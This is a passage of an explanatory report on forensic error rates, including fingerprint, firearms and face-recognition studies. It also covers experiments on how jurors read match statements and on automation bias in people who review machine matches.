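The other figure comes from the *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, a test of the four-stage fingerprint method. Examiners made 42 errors in 995 conclusive answers, or about 1 in 24, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1 in 18. But 35 of the 42 looked like clerical errors. Without them, the rate is 7 in 960, or 1 in 137, with an upper bound of 1 in 73. PCAST considered it wrong to remove errors after seeing the results. A clerical error can also send someone to jail, though a laboratory would prevent clerical errors and errors of judgement in different ways.

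The figures of one in 306 and one in 18 are rates among comparisons of different fingers, so they don't show what share of identifications is wrong. The formula treats every answer as independent. In the 2025 study, one person made most of the false positives, so the uncertainty about examiners in general is larger than the formula implies.

### How to count an inconclusive answer

In a made-up test, examiners compare 1,000 pairs from different sources. They exclude 590, wrongly identify 10 and call 400 inconclusive. If the researchers count inconclusive answers as correct, the false positive rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If they leave those answers out, it is 10 in 600, or 1.7%. If they count them as errors, it is 410 in 1,000, or 41%.

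Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, made these calculations for the 2011 fingerprint study and a 2023 bullet study. They split the firearms examiners into those who sometimes excluded a bullet because of its fine scratches and those who never did.

| Inconclusive answers count as | Made-up test | Fingerprints | Bullets, sometimes excluded | Bullets, never excluded |
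|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Left out | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 100% |
| Errors | 41% | 21% | 58% | 100% |

The middle row shows 100% because these examiners never exclude on fine scratches, so when the bullets come from different guns, their only conclusive answers are wrong identifications. Some may have been following a laboratory policy. The FBI, for example, whose examiners did not take part, forbids such exclusions unless the examiner has access to a gun of the same make and model.

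Published studies usually count inconclusive answers as correct, which gives the lowest error rate. Supporters argue that an examiner who cannot tell should say so, and that examiners should not lose marks for caution. Critics reply that an examiner could then get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" to everything. They also point out that an inconclusive answer can harm an innocent suspect whom a better examiner would have excluded.

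Luby and Kadane look at who gives the inconclusive answers. If two of eight examiners call everything inconclusive and the others call nothing inconclusive, the examiners are the cause. If all eight call the same one of four items inconclusive, the item is. Real results fall in between, so they calculate how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners and how much between items:

$$\text{share due to examiners}=\frac{\text{variance between examiners}}{\text{variance between examiners}+\text{variance between items}}$$

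For pairs from different sources, differences between examiners account for 15.5% of the variation in inconclusive answers for fingerprints and 74% for bullets, among examiners who sometimes excluded. Most inconclusive answers on fingerprints therefore reflect poor marks, while those on bullets depend heavily on which examiner gets the case. If the same shares of inconclusive answers are counted as errors, the error rates are roughly 3% for fingerprints and 43% for bullets. The shares also depend on the items tested, because a study with items of similar difficulty has less variation between items, which raises the share due to examiners.

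Most of the failures in a 43% failure rate are cases where the examiner did not clear someone, so even that rate would not mean that 43% of innocent suspects face a false identification. A single error rate combines these two harms, and a court needs to know about each separately.

Likelihood ratios avoid the choice by giving each answer its own value. In the 2025 fingerprint study, an identification was roughly 300 times as common when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers (62.6% divided by 0.2%). An inconclusive answer was only 1.4 times as common, so it should barely change anyone's view. In the bullet study, answers without a conclusion were about a third as common for bullets from the same gun as for bullets from different guns, so a juror who took "inconclusive" as neutral would miss evidence that favoured the defendant.

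### Missing answers

Some examiners who enroll in accuracy studies never answer or stop partway through. Khan and Carriquiry looked at the data behind the false positive rate in a palm print study and found that 44% of the examiners supplied no usable answers, and the rest left out 37% of their items. If examiners tend to skip the comparisons they find hardest, the remaining answers make them look more accurate than they are.

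Khan and Carriquiry used statistical models to account for missing answers and showed that an error rate reported as 0.4% could be 8.4% or more. It could exceed 28% if inconclusive answers also counted as missing. These figures show how much the missing answers could matter, but they are not better estimates of the true rate, because the models include no direct information about why people failed to answer. Studies rarely publish the data that would help. Firearms studies have similar problems. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) reviewed the published tests and found flaws in all of them.

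### Benchmarks for face search

An algorithm returns a result for every test item, and researchers can run it millions of times. NIST tests face searches on several kinds of photograph, including mugshots and pictures from border kiosks, where travellers often look away from the camera or stand partly outside the frame. Algorithms miss more people in the kiosk pictures than in the mugshots. A 2019 NIST report found that many algorithms had higher false positive rates for women and Black people, but some showed no measurable gap in searches, so an agency needs results for the algorithm it uses.

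Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested how poorer image quality affects face recognition. This is the earlier version of their experiment with computer-generated faces. They generated 50,000 faces and drew 167 of them for a gallery. They ran 167 searches, about half of them for people in the gallery, and repeated the whole procedure 256 times with new samples. They varied contrast, brightness, blur, pose and resolution one at a time, and used ArcFace, an open face recognition model, with a fixed threshold.

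Blur and low resolution caused the most misses. False positives were most common near the original image quality, where their rate was about a twentieth of the peak rate for misses. Black women had the highest error rates overall. As image quality fell, the gap between groups narrowed for false positives and widened for misses.

The narrowing gap in false positives between groups is only limited reassurance, because at a fixed threshold a poor enough image matches nobody from any group. Police who lower the threshold lose that protection against false matches.

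The researchers also conclude that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even under the worst conditions they tested. They compare a false positive rate of 0.0001% for faces with 0.1% for fingerprints and 1.01% for firearms. The three figures come from very different tests, and the comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion:

- The face figure comes from a 2019 NIST test that compared two good photographs at a time. It is a setting more than a finding, because NIST fixes the false match rate by choosing a threshold and then measures how many true matches the algorithm misses.
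- The fingerprint examiners judged pairs that a search of 58 million people had already selected for their resemblance. The fair comparison would be with faces at the top of a candidate list.
- The face figure is also a rate per comparison, and one search of a national gallery makes millions of comparisons.

The experiment's rates don't carry over to large galleries either. Suppose 0.1% of searches in a gallery of 167 returned a stranger. That is about one false match in 167,000 comparisons, and at the same threshold, one search of Britain's 19 million custody photographs would return more than 100 strangers. The probes were also altered copies of the gallery images, whereas a real probe shows the person on another day, perhaps years older, and usually has several kinds of damage at once.

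Computer-generated faces add some uncertainty. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) found that accuracy on them can differ substantially from accuracy on real faces, though researchers can adjust the simulated damage until the two match. The general finding that blur causes misses is probably reliable, but the exact rates are not.

A benchmark error rate applies only to the combination of algorithm, threshold, gallery and image type that was tested. A grainy probe image changes the scores, so neither error rate measured on passport photographs holds at the same threshold. Operators can also alter the probe. Cuellar and colleagues cite a police officer who copied facial features from sharp photographs and pasted them onto a suspect's blurry face before searching. No benchmark includes that step, and the search may match the added features rather than the suspect's own.

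### From an average to one case

The 2011 fingerprint study shows that an average error rate can obscure large differences between types of marks. Four of the five marks that led to false positives came from galvanized metal, where the processing often left light ridges on a dark, cluttered background, but only 18% of the marks in the different-finger pairs came from that surface. If the comparisons were divided in the same proportion, the false positive rate was at least 0.5% for galvanized metal and at most 0.06% for everything else. Six errors are too few to trust those exact figures, and nobody had predicted the pattern. But the overall rate of 0.1% matches neither group, and a juror who heard it in a case about a smudged mark on galvanized metal would have been given too low a figure.

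The average also covers examiners of unequal skill. Each examiner in the 2011 study saw about 33 different-finger pairs, far too few to measure an individual false positive rate near 0.1%. By PCAST's method, an examiner who made no false positives on 33 pairs could still have a true rate of almost 9%.

An average error rate can disprove a claim that examiners never err, help a court compare disciplines, and serve as a starting point when nothing more specific is available. To estimate the chance of error in one case, an expert would need results for marks of similar quality, found in a similar way, and ideally judged by the same examiner. Few test answers meet these conditions, so an estimate based on them is more relevant to the case but less precise.

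Examiners may also behave differently in a test than they do at work. Most of those in the 2011 study were volunteers, and people who doubt their ability may be less likely to volunteer. They knew they were being tested, which could have made them more careful, or quicker to answer "inconclusive". But their results were anonymous and nobody would go to prison because of a mistake, so some may have taken less care than usual. The test also had no second examiner to check identifications, as there normally would be, and no case information that could bias them. Some of these differences make the published error rates too low and others make them too high, and the studies cannot show which effect is larger.

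Ulery and colleagues acknowledged that examiners ideally would not know they were being tested, but thought this would be hard to arrange across many agencies. A single laboratory can do it by mixing test items into ordinary casework, but the results describe only that laboratory. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, told Undark (2026) that setting one laboratory's tests of firearms examiners beside the national studies "is comparing apples to oranges". The same objection applies when a court uses a national study to judge an examiner in one laboratory.

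## Experiments on wording: what people understand from a statement of match

Detectives, judges and jurors receive the result of a comparison as a sentence in a report or a line on a screen, and the same result can be worded in several ways. Psychologists have tested how people react to each wording, mostly by asking members of the public to act as jurors in an invented case.

### One finding in five forms

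Suppose software compares a camera still with a custody photograph, and the pair scores above a set threshold. Half of same-person pairs score above that threshold, compared with one in 1,000 different-person pairs, so the likelihood ratio is 500.

| Form | What the report would say | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical conclusion | The two images show the same person. | How strong the evidence is |
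| Verbal scale | The findings provide moderately strong support for the same person rather than different people. | Whether the ratio is nearer 100 or 1,000 |
| Numerical likelihood ratio | The findings are 500 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show different people. | The prior odds, and how reliable the 500 is |
| Match with an error rate | The images match. The software wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people. | How often it recognises the right person |
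| Bare similarity score | Similarity: 0.83 | How often strangers score as high |

A categorical conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption. Thompson (2018), in *How Should Forensic Scientists Present Source Conclusions?*, gives the example of a DNA profile found in one person in a million. More than 300 people in the United States would share it, so an examiner who names the suspect as the source must be relying on something besides the profile, such as a belief about who could have been at the scene.

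The error-rate version omits how often the software recognises true pairs, and this gap is easy to miss. If the software recognised only one in 1,000 true pairs at that threshold, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the result would be worthless, but the sentence in the table would not change.

The verbal wording comes from a scale based on ENFSI's guideline for European laboratories. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the scale. Support is "weak" for likelihood ratios from 2 to 10, "moderate" up to 100, "moderately strong" up to 1,000, "strong" up to 10,000, "very strong" up to a million and "extremely strong" beyond that. Under the guideline, examiners should settle on a likelihood ratio first and then look up the phrase. The Netherlands Forensic Institute had used likelihood ratios in all its departments since 2010, and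 ENFSI wanted nearly sixty laboratories to follow, according to the institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015).

The boundaries are arbitrary and differ between scales. "Much more probable" means a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 on the scale based on ENFSI's guideline, but Aggadi and colleagues report that it means 100 to 1,000 in guidance from the UK's Forensic Science Regulator.

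### How strong the words sound

Thompson, Grady and colleagues (2018), in *Perceived strength of forensic scientists’ reporting statements about source conclusions*, ran three studies comparing these phrases. They showed people two statements at a time and asked which was stronger evidence that two fingerprints or two biological samples had the same source. The participants were jury-eligible American adults recruited online. In one study each person judged about sixteen pairs, and a statistical model combined the answers into a ranking.

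For fingerprints, people ranked "identified" as equally strong as a statement that the chance of so much agreement between different people's prints was 1 in 100,000. They ranked a chance of 1 in 10 million as stronger. They also saw the word "match" alone as extremely strong, although an examiner may mean only that the two prints share the features he looked at.

In the 2025 fingerprint study, an identification had a likelihood ratio of roughly 300. If people take "identified" to mean 1 in 100,000, they think the evidence is about 300 times stronger than that study supports. Thompson makes a similar comparison with the 2011 study and puts the likelihood ratio nearer 1,000 than 100,000. But these rankings show only how statements compare with each other, not how much weight a juror would give any of them in a trial.

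People understood "weak support" and "moderate support" roughly as the British scale in the study intended. On that scale, "extremely strong support" is used only for ratios above a million, but people took it to be no stronger than 1 in 100,000.

A scale that listeners understand can still mislead them if examiners pick the wrong phrase. Aggadi and colleagues checked the phrases that face examiners chose in two ENFSI proficiency tests, using the pairs for which the pooled answers gave a ratio above 1. For the median pair, 75% of examiners chose a phrase that implied a higher ratio than the pooled answers supported. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* warns of the same problem with bullets. Aggadi and colleagues suspect that the large numbers in the scales came from DNA analysis, where ratios in the millions are common.

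Fingerprint examiners seem to be more careful with the strongest phrase, "extremely strong support". Busey found in *Calibrating Forensic Testimony Statements* that they reserved it for the comparisons with the most evidence.

### When weak support counts against the prosecution

A likelihood ratio of 4.5 is weak evidence that the suspect is the source, but a juror who hears it should still become slightly more suspicious of him. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments that tested this with undergraduates and people recruited online. When the expert said that the evidence gave "weak or limited support" to the prosecution's account, most participants became less convinced of the defendant's guilt, which researchers call the weak-evidence effect.

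A later experiment by Martire's group compared ways to prevent it. Morrison and colleagues give the share of participants who moved in the wrong direction:

| How the expert expressed weak support | Share who moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| Words, with the whole scale shown | 32% |
| A number | 13% |

Thompson suggests that people take "weak support" to describe how probable guilt is, rather than how much the evidence adds. Seeing the whole scale may help because it shows that "weak" is on the prosecution's side of neutral. The effect did not appear in reverse, as people did not on average become more suspicious when the expert reported weak support for the defence.

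Face comparisons often fall in this range. In the NIST study of face examiners that Aggadi and colleagues reanalysed, six of the twelve same-person pairs had ratios between 1 and 10. In court, the misreading would favour the defendant. A detective who made the same mistake might drop a useful lead, though these experiments did not include any detectives.

### Large ratios, small changes of mind

Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018), in *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, gave a nationally representative sample of jury-eligible Americans an invented robbery case. A fingerprint examiner testified either in categorical terms or with a probability, in wording developed by a US Army laboratory. Participants who heard the categorical conclusion and those who heard a strong probabilistic one gave about the same estimates of how likely it was that the defendant had left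 the prints and had committed the robbery. Weaker probabilistic evidence lowered these estimates, but participants did not otherwise distinguish between prints with different match probabilities.

Other experiments show the same insensitivity. In the 2013 study, a ratio of 495,000 had no more effect on people than a ratio of 450. In a 2023 experiment that Morrison and colleagues describe, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect. Ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had a larger effect, which was about the same for all three. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into two groups, small and large, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. They drew this hypothesis from earlier results and recommend testing it with at least two values on each side of the boundary.

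To measure how much weight people give an expert's likelihood ratio, researchers ask them for their odds before and after the testimony and divide the later odds by the earlier odds. Someone who moves from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1 has used an effective likelihood ratio of 8. In the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, the effective ratio was nearly always lower than the one the expert gave. When the expert gave a ratio of one million, the median effective ratio was often less than ten, whether the expert used numbers or words.

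Thompson doubts that jurors undervalue forensic evidence, partly because of how the studies collected their answers. Someone who can answer only with whole percentages from 1 to 99 cannot express an effective ratio above 9,801. Many studies also asked about guilt, which depends on more than whose fingerprint it is. Participants may also reasonably suspect a laboratory mistake. Given the error rates in the fingerprint tests, a juror is right to refuse to treat a fingerprint match as million-to-one evidence.

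People can also give evidence too much weight. In one study by Thompson's group, the chance of a coincidental DNA match was one in a trillion, but the chance of a false match through laboratory contamination was one in 100, so the total chance of a false match was about one in 100. Some participants still gave the DNA evidence more weight than that total justified. A vendor can lead people to make the same mistake by quoting a tiny false match rate measured on passport photographs when the probe image is a blurred still.

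Most of these experiments used short summaries of testimony. In a 2025 study, Bali and Martire gave people an entire expert report and found no significant difference between a categorical conclusion, a verbal term, a likelihood ratio and a random match probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person would match. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, takes this as support for likelihood ratios, since the simpler wording was no easier to use. It also notes that the result conflicts with earlier studies in which the form of the conclusion mattered. Other parts of a long report may influence readers more than the sentence that states the conclusion.

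The type of evidence also affects how people vote. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, had 897 people read about a robbery in which either a fingerprint or a voice comparison linked the defendant to the crime. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with the fingerprint as with the voice comparison. Jurors may not treat a face search like either of these.

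### Reading the ratio backwards

The most common misreading is the prosecutor's fallacy, which ignores the prior odds and treats the likelihood ratio as the odds that the suspect is the source, or that he is guilty. If 2,000 people, including the suspect, were equally likely to be the person in the camera still before the comparison, a likelihood ratio of 500 gives a 20% probability that the picture shows the suspect. Someone who ignores the prior odds would put it at 99.8%. Even the correct figure of 20% is not the probability of guilt, because the man in the picture may have done nothing wrong.

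The measured rate of this mistake depends heavily on how researchers test for it. Some check whether a participant's own estimate equals the number that the fallacy would produce. By that test, between 2% and 17% of participants made the mistake in the studies that Morrison and colleagues compare. Others show people a statement that contains the fallacy and ask whether it is correct. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, a 2015 study of 541 people, 86% of those who had heard a likelihood ratio accepted at least one such statement, as did 78% of those who had heard a random match probability, but only 26% of those who had heard a verbal phrase.

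Neither method is reliable. The first misses people who reason backwards and then round their answer. The second may count people who accept a sentence because it resembles the testimony. That would explain why the verbal group did so well, since the false statements contained numbers and their testimony did not. In another study, 84% of those who had heard a verbal phrase accepted a false statement. But Thompson reports that people who accepted the fallacy were more likely to vote for conviction, so accepting it is probably more than careless reading.

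Professionals also make this mistake. In a 1998 study, criminal justice professionals judged fallacious statements from real trials to be correct in 15% of their answers, compared with 32% for forensic science students and 69% for forensic medicine students.

An obvious remedy is for the expert to explain what the likelihood ratio means. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) tested this in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, using videos of an expert on voice comparison. They excluded people who began with even odds, because for them the right answer and the fallacy give the same number. Of the remaining participants who heard the explanation, 3% updated their odds correctly and 13% committed the fallacy, compared with 0.7% and 17% of those who did not hear it. The researchers did not consider this convincing evidence that the explanation helped.

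Hearing lawyers argue both sides may reduce the fallacy more than an expert's explanation does. In a 1987 experiment, 13% of participants gave answers that fitted the fallacy. In a second experiment, where participants also read lawyers' arguments about the evidence, 3% did. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but jurors in a real trial will hear corrections from lawyers as well as from experts.

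### Which form to report

Supporters of categorical conclusions can point out that somebody has to decide whether to charge the suspect, and that a plain answer is easy to act on. It is also easy to test, because researchers can count the wrong identifications. Most examiners who compare patterns by eye have no database from which to calculate a ratio, and their guesses can be poor. Morrison and colleagues report that handwriting examiners' estimates of the frequency of certain features were off by an average of 20 percentage points.

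The experiments weaken this case. People take "identified" as a stronger claim than the error rates justify, and a prosecutor would lose little by dropping the word, because the mock jurors in the study by Garrett and colleagues found strong probabilistic testimony about as persuasive.

Supporters of likelihood ratios answer that an examiner has to judge both probabilities anyway, and that stating them lets the other side challenge them. Morrison and colleagues consider every other form logically untenable, because only the ratio is limited to what the comparison can show. No experiment can refute that argument, since a statement can be correct and still be widely misunderstood. Experiments can help decide how to word the ratio, but their results conflict. Numbers reduce the weak-evidence effect, while verbal phrases may reduce the backwards reading. None of the 17 papers tested a ratio in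 words, such as "much more probable if the prints came from the same finger", although the Netherlands Forensic Institute says examiners usually report this way.

In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer object to experts simply handing over a likelihood ratio. They propose that experts explore a "lattice of assumptions" by recalculating the ratio under different sets of assumptions to see how much it changes. One of their examples uses scores from automated fingerprint comparison. A ratio that stays between 400 and 600 deserves more trust than one that ranges from 5 to 50,000, but a report that gives only "500" looks the same in both cases.

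*A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) says everybody already agrees a court should not accept an expert's ratio without further thought. If so, the remaining dispute is about how much of the working an expert must show.

Error rates avoid part of the problem, because a count of right and wrong answers doesn't depend on the expert's beliefs. PCAST wanted examiners to state such a rate along with each identification. But the rate is an average and may not fit the case, and jurors may also struggle to understand it. Thompson describes a study of bullet lead in which students received statistics showing that the evidence was worthless, but recognised this only after discussing it in groups. Real juries deliberate too, but most of these experiments leave that step out.

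Another proposal is to show investigators no score. Dillon's "93% match" passed from a sergeant's search to an officer's notes and then to a warrant application, and it never meant what it appeared to mean. Without the number, the officer would have had only a photograph of a possible suspect. But in the National Physical Laboratory's test, top candidates with high scores were nearly always right and those with low scores nearly always wrong, and an officer who sees no scores cannot tell them apart. An agency could solve this by returning only candidates who score above a high threshold, or by letting only trained staff see the scores. The courtroom experiments do not address whether investigators should see scores, but Mueller's comparison of scores with yes-or-no outputs does.

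Thompson concludes that the easier a form of statement is to understand, the harder it is to justify. For a court, the best compromise is probably a number with its verbal equivalent, the whole scale and the test results behind it. No experiment has shown one form to be best overall, so this is a judgement.

### What the Justice Department forbids

The US Justice Department has taken a different approach and listed claims that its examiners may not make. Its proposed rules for fingerprint testimony barred three:

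- that two prints came from the same source "to the absolute exclusion of all other sources"
- that the examiner's certainty is absolute or "numerically calculated"
- that the method is infallible or has a zero error rate

The version of the uniform language approved in 2018 also banned the word "individualize" and the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", according to Forensic Resources' *Uniform language for testimony and reporting for fingerprints*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) revised the rules for reports completed after August 15, 2020.

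Under these rules, the FBI could not have called its match of Mayfield's print a "100% identification". But the rules bind only the department's own examiners, so state and local laboratories may ignore them. In Britain, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication* covers anyone who carries out regulated forensic work and gives evidence on matters outside a court's ordinary knowledge.

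Forensic Resources also objects that the American wording still lets examiners claim more than the data support. An examiner who avoids every banned phrase can still say that two prints came from the same source, which people hear as very strong evidence, and doesn't have to say how often such conclusions are wrong. The bans may also not change many verdicts. Springer, a research assistant at the US Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, summarises several studies in which the share of guilty verdicts stayed about the same however the expert worded a match, and fell slightly only when the result was inconclusive. These findings don't justify permitting false claims, but they suggest that the rules should also require examiners to state certain facts.

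### Wording for a face search

ENFSI's guideline is for reports to a court, in which an examiner weighs two competing accounts of where a trace came from. Police usually run a face search before they have a suspect, so the results screen needs different wording. The ban on numerical certainty can easily apply there too, and would rule out "93% match". People hear "match" as near proof, so the word should probably be replaced with "candidate", which is more accurate.

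The required facts are harder to settle. Using the laboratory's results at a threshold of 0.80, a notice might read:

> This is a possible lead, not an identification. The software searched a gallery of 180,000 custody photographs and found three similar faces. The person in your picture may not be in the gallery, in which case all three are the wrong person. In tests with clear photographs, 27 of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery still returned somebody. Your picture is blurred, and these tests did not cover pictures like it.

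The notice has to state the gallery size because the error rate depends on it. If the algorithm follows NIST's formula, the same threshold in a gallery of 19 million would produce about three false candidates per search on average, so a rate from the smaller gallery would be badly misleading. The rate also differs greatly between groups, which the average of 27 in 1,000 doesn't show. A better notice would give the rate for people like the one in the picture, or else the highest rate for any group.

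The officer can judge from the image quality whether the tested rate applies at all. If nobody has tested the software on images as poor as the one submitted, the notice should include that fact instead of a rate measured on better images. For the worst images, the system could be set to show no faces.

The most important statement is that the person may not be on the list, because a ranked list suggests that one of its entries must be right. An experiment that Thompson describes supports wording this warning in terms of people. Mock jurors gave a DNA match much less weight when they read that one in 1,000 people in Houston would also match than when they read that the suspect had a 0.1% chance of matching if he was not the source. The two statements describe equally strong evidence, but the first makes it easier to imagine another person who matches. But it can also lead people to dismiss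 a match entirely because somebody else might match, an error called the defense attorney's fallacy.

A notice that appears only on the screen offers no protection when the people acting on the result don't see it. The Jacksonville Beach officer did not run the search himself, and the judge who signed the warrant saw only what the officer wrote. For both of them to see it, the software would have to print the same facts on every result that leaves the system, and the officer would have to attach that page to the warrant application.

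## Experiments on people who review machine matches

Agencies that search for faces and fingerprints rely on human reviewers to reject the wrong candidates. Reviewers usually see the software's ranking, score or verdict beside the images. To measure its effect, psychologists give people images with known answers and vary the output shown with them. Reviewers may accept a wrong answer from the machine (automation bias) or overrule a right one (under-reliance).

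### Rankings, labels and scores

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dror and colleagues (2012) ran fingerprint database searches and shuffled each candidate list before a working examiner saw it, so that the order gave no information about which print matched. The examiners still spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

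In a normal list, the first candidate is more likely than the others to be the right person, as the National Physical Laboratory's face test showed. So the shuffled lists show that rank influences examiners, but not that examiners would make fewer mistakes if they couldn't see it. The influence does most harm when the right person is missing from the list and a lookalike is ranked first.

Labels affect judgements of faces in a similar way. Howard and colleagues (2020) showed people 12 pairs of faces, each labelled "same" or "different", supposedly by face recognition software. Only half the labels were correct. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports that people's similarity ratings moved towards the label whether it was right or wrong. But the experiment did not measure how the same people performed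 without labels. The researchers also chose which pairs got a wrong label, whereas real software mostly errs on lookalikes and on unusually different pictures of the same person.

Stewart and Kukucka tested the effects of scores and biographical information on 149 American adults, who played the role of face examiners online. Each person saw two probe images from real security footage, with three candidates for each. The researchers had found the candidates through a reverse image search, so all of them were presumably innocent and the right answer was always "none of them".

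In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the probe (4.21 on average), followed by the middle one (3.58) and the lowest (3.20). But the scores didn't affect whom they picked as the culprit. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the candidate with a score of 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84.

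In the other task, the candidates came with randomly assigned biographical details. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions, 26.2% chose the man who had been in prison at the time, and 22.6% chose the veteran. The effect on similarity ratings was weaker. The man with convictions scored 3.53 and the veteran 3.14, and the overall difference among the three was not quite statistically significant.

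About a quarter of those who picked somebody therefore chose a man who could not have committed the crime. They may have noticed the word "prison" but not the dates. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one mistake on a six-item attention check, but only 21 of the 149 people would have remained, so they kept everybody. Because so many participants were inattentive, the finding that scores did not affect picks is weak evidence that scores are harmless. It is also unclear whether biographical details influence picks more than scores do, because all the faces in the score task were White and all those in the biography task were Black.

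A criminal record may be relevant to whether a man committed a robbery, but not to whether two pictures show the same face. If the record influences the comparison and a detective then adds it to the case as separate evidence, it counts twice. Professional experience does not prevent this contextual bias. In a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton, which Stewart and Kukucka also describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

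### A score or a yes-or-no answer

If any output can influence a reviewer, an agency has to decide which kind to show. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared showing a similarity score with showing only a verdict. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people. They judged each pair first unaided and then again after seeing the software's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1 and knew that 0.5 was the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The software was right on every pair, and both groups knew that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

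Both groups improved by about the same amount, and nobody reached 100%, although anyone could have done so by copying the software. But the group that saw only verdicts became more inclined to answer "match", and so was more likely to miss the pairs that showed different people. They had apparently come to expect matches after seeing a long run of "match" verdicts. The shift appeared within the first 40 pairs and also affected the answers people gave before they saw the software's output.

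The output also affected the groups' confidence differently. People who saw scores changed their answers a lot when the score was far from the threshold and only a little when it was close. Those who saw verdicts gained as much confidence on borderline pairs as on clear ones.

This favours showing a score, if the score is informative and the reviewer knows the threshold. The scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment were random, so the two results are compatible. But the two groups in Mueller's study took part in consecutive experiments rather than being randomly assigned. Carragher and Hancock made a similar comparison and found no reliable benefit from adding a score to the verdict, though their participants could answer only "same" or "different", so the experiment could not detect a change in confidence.

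### Why assisted people do worse than the machine

White and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists from a commercial face search. Each list held the eight faces most similar to the probe from a database of millions. Carragher and Hancock report that participants found the right person in only 45% of the lists that included that person, and correctly rejected only 45% of the lists that did not. Both the students in the study and the passport officers, who used such software every day, got more than half the lists wrong. If half the lists in an agency's work contained the right person, at these rates at least 55% of the faces people picked would be wrong.

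Carragher and Hancock studied the simpler task of comparing two faces. In five experiments, British adults judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 with the software's answer. The answers came from a real neural network that had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers created errors by reversing some of them, usually on the pairs closest to the network's threshold. In most of the experiments, participants knew exactly how accurate the software was.

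| Software's accuracy | What was different | People alone | People with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Verdict and score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Verdict only | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Accuracy not disclosed | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
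| 54.8% | Verdict only | 73.9% | 73.6% |

Good software made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the software alone. Some arithmetic shows why. Let m be the software's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the reviewer accepts, and c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. Then:

$$\text{accuracy of the team}=m\,a+(1-m)\,c$$

The team beats the software only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − m)c is greater than m(1 − a). In the first row of the table, the software was wrong on two of the 84 pairs. A reviewer who caught both errors could overrule at most one right answer and still beat the software. The average participant made about 14 mistakes. At most two of these came from accepting the software's errors, so at least 12 came from overruling right answers.

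Overruling the software did harm because people mostly could not tell which of its answers were wrong. One reason is that people and software tend to struggle with the same faces. In the experiments, when two pictures showed the same person, the network gave lower scores to the pairs that people most often got wrong. This relationship was weaker for pairs showing different people.

Shared difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. In one experiment, the software erred only on eight pairs that nearly everyone gets right unaided. Someone who overruled it on those pairs and accepted every other answer would have scored close to 100%. Carragher and Hancock expected people to beat the software this time, but participants scored 82.9% and became less accurate on the eight easy pairs once they saw the software's wrong answers.

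More encouragingly, the poor software, which was right only 54.8% of the time, did not reduce people's accuracy, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They seem to have noticed that it was unreliable overall, although they could not tell which of its answers to reject.

### Trust and time pressure

Since most of the lost accuracy came from overruling the software when it was right, more trust in good software should help. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested this with 160 Americans and software that was 95% accurate. Participants averaged 82% accuracy alone and 91% with the software. The 130 who said they trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points, and the 30 who did not by about 6. A few people scored 100%.

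Participants knew the software's accuracy, yet on average they predicted they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the software alone. Their confidence in their own ability was almost unrelated to how well they did, so an agency cannot identify good reviewers by asking how confident they are.

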